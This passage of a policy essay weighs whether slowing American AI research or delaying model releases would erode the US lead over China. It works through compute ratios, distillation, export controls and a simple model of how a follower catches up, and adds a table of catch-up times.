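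ChinaTalk argues that 6.5 months is, if anything, too low an estimate of the benefit of drafting, because the figure covers distillation but not cheaper data, stolen secrets or ideas that spread by word of mouth. ChinaTalk also adds about two months to the American lead to account for models that companies use internally before release.

### Limits on research and delays in release

ChinaTalk reaches separate conclusions about two ways of slowing down. The first is to limit research inputs, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, as in Gan's model, so giving up a large share of it would reduce the lead less than one might expect.

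By the Institute for Progress's figures, if American companies cut their research compute by three-quarters, it would fall from 16 times China's to 4 times, and the lead that compute alone predicts would fall from 13 months to 6.5. If following the leaders still halved that lead, China would end up a little over three months behind. If following always saved 6.5 months, the lead would disappear, but this is less plausible because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer.

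The second way is to keep developing at full speed but wait longer to release each model. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, since capabilities keep growing. It expects release delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. If American companies hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers wait about six more months for new models to learn from.

Delaying a model's release only blocks the ways of catching up that require access to the released model. It doesn't prevent theft or stop researchers from taking what they know to a competitor. A company that holds back a valuable model for six more months also has to protect it for that much longer.

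ChinaTalk concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China before regulating AI. The argument is stronger for a limited slowdown than for an indefinite one.

### Is compute a more important lead?

Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its compute rather than its lead of a few months. A country with more compute can slow its research and still keep up, because it can run more experiments and more AI researchers whenever it chooses.

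He estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which matches the exponent in Gan's model. With that advantage, an American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed using about two sevenths of its own compute, if their models were equally capable and they were equally good at research. It could use the rest for customers, safety and security.

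The United States could also run far more copies of its models. Suppose it has nine units of compute and China has one, and China uses half of its unit for research. If the United States spends the same amount on research, it has 8.5 units left to run models and China has 0.5, which is Parrack's ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each matched China's research separately, the ratio would be 15 to 1. Either way, if the two countries' models were equally capable, the United States would have many more AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

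This advantage would be less reassuring if a small lead in capability were decisive. If the first country to build a system with some critical ability could disable its rival's data centres, it might not matter how many weaker systems the rival could run. Parrack's case is most convincing if AI keeps adding to a country's strength gradually.

Parrack also argues that pacing may slow companies only a little, because haste causes accidents that force them to stop. OpenAI's pauses and its shelved release in 2026 are examples. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, so they support the argument better for a mild slowdown than for a large one.

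His strongest point may be about security. If China can steal a model's weights, an American lead can disappear overnight, and faster research only gives China a better model to steal. Pacing gives companies time to improve their security, but they have to use the time for that.

Parrack considers three objections to relying on the compute advantage.

If China pooled all its compute in one project while American companies remained divided, a company with a quarter of America's nine units would still have 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project. By the square-root rule, it would do research 1.5 times as fast. Only companies with less than a ninth of the American total would be slower than the Chinese project. Pooling would therefore hurt the smaller American developers most, and those might include the most capable one.

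**Export controls might fail.** American policy maintains much of the gap. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies rent nearly a quarter of their compute remotely and get another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, losing a quarter of its compute would set China back by just over a month. If controls failed and China tripled its compute, it would gain about five months.

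ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives a much larger figure for the new rule, but that figure measures a lead in compute rather than capability. The article also expresses doubt that the government will enforce the rule.

**The United States might lose its lead by accident.** The AI Futures Project responds that the country could speed up again if Chinese dominance seemed imminent. But estimates of the gap differ by several months, and a large training run takes perhaps three months, so the government would have to lift its limits while the lead still looked comfortable.

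### When the leader goes at half speed

A simple case shows how a follower's dependence on the leader affects the timing. The leader is seven months ahead of a single follower, and both have been advancing at the same speed. Following the leader closes a fixed share of the gap that would exist if the follower relied only on its own chips and research. If that share is 50 percent, the follower would be 14 months behind on its own, much as ChinaTalk estimates for China.

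If the leader's pace halves, the follower's own research continues at full speed, but the help it gets from the leader grows only half as fast. A follower that gets 50 percent of its progress from the leader slows to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 percent of its earlier pace. It then gains a quarter of a month on the leader every month and closes the seven-month gap after 28 months.

| Share of the gap that following closes | Follower's distance behind without following | Follower's pace after the leader slows | Gap after one year | Time until the gap closes |
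|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 months | 100% | 1 month | 14 months |
| 25% | 9.3 months | 88% | 2.5 months | 19 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 75% | 4 months | 28 months |
| 75% | 28 months | 63% | 5.5 months | 56 months |
| 90% | 70 months | 55% | 6.4 months | 140 months |

The gaps are in months of work at the leader's original speed. The general formula for the time until the gap closes is

2 × present gap / (1 − share).

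The follower's own research is faster than the slowed leader's, so the gap eventually closes unless the follower depends completely on the leader. If new chip controls cut the follower's own pace by a quarter, the time needed to close the gap in the 50 percent case doubles to 56 months. If they cut it by half, the gap never closes.

If the leader stops completely, the gap closes twice as fast. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up after a halt. If the lead is six months, this implies that following closes about half of the gap, in line with ChinaTalk's estimate.

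Someone who measures the gap by dates, as scaling01 does in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, could easily misread a slowdown. In the 50 percent case, the leader is only four months of full-speed work ahead after a year. But that work took the leader eight months at half speed, so the follower's best model matches one the leader had eight months earlier. Measured by dates, the gap has grown from seven months to eight. On Epoch AI's scale, where full-speed progress is 14 points a year, it has shrunk from about 8 points to 5.

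The same case can represent a release delay. Suppose the leader keeps its full speed but withholds each new model for six months, and the follower can learn only from released models. The follower ends up halfway between where it would be alone, 14 months behind, and the newest model it can study, which is six months old. It is then ten months behind the leader's best model, compared with seven without the delay. But customers can buy only the leader's released models, so the leader's lead in the market shrinks from seven months to four.

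### How dependent are the followers?

The dependence share is the most important number in this case, and nobody has measured it well. One clue comes from ByteDance, whose founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. He thought distillation could help a company keep closing the gap with the leaders but would rarely help it overtake them. If other Chinese companies have neglected their own research in favour of copying, they might advance more slowly without a leader to copy than the simple case assumes.

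American countermeasures could provide better evidence. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it doubts that this will last. If Chinese progress barely slows while the defences hold, Beren's view will look much stronger.

This is hard to measure because the new chip rule arrived at almost the same time. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a way to tell the effects apart. He expects the loss of distillation to hinder the training that refines existing models, which would delay minor updates first. A shortage of compute should mainly delay the large training runs behind new flagship models.

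The first reports are about flagship models. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected release in November, and one source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that if the company lost all its overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months. A delay that begins within weeks of the rule is more likely to result from lost compute than from weaker distillation, but it could also have ordinary causes.

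### Companies in the same country

The case for slowing down is much weaker for one American company acting alone. American developers are often only about three months apart, and their compute is more equal. A rival with as much compute as the leader could have made much of the leader's progress itself, so it depends less on following the leader. A rival that did not depend on the leader at all would close a three-month gap in six months if the leader went at half speed. Even if half of its catching up came from following the leader, it would need only a year.

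Cutting compute also hurts a company more when its lead is small. At 3.25 months per doubling, a company that halves its research compute loses about three months. That is a quarter of the 13-month lead that compute would give American developers over China, but all of a typical lead over another American company.

Customers who switch developers make the difference larger. ChinaTalk expects that revenue lost by American companies in a slowdown would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. A business that leaves Anthropic can easily move to OpenAI, which can then spend the money on chips. If this spending raised the rival's pace by a fifth, the rival would close the three-month gap in just over four months instead of six. The customer could also choose an open-weight model, since the best of these lag by about four months.

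A company that slows its research might keep its customers for a while by using the chips freed from research to serve them better. This could work well while computing power is scarce, since some customers care more about price and reliability than about the best model. It would work less well once a rival's model could do valuable tasks that the slower company's model could not.

If only one American company slows down, Chinese developers do not have to, because they can distil its American rivals' models and copy those rivals' methods. The benefit that ChinaTalk and Parrack expect from pacing therefore depends on a common rule covering all the leading American developers.
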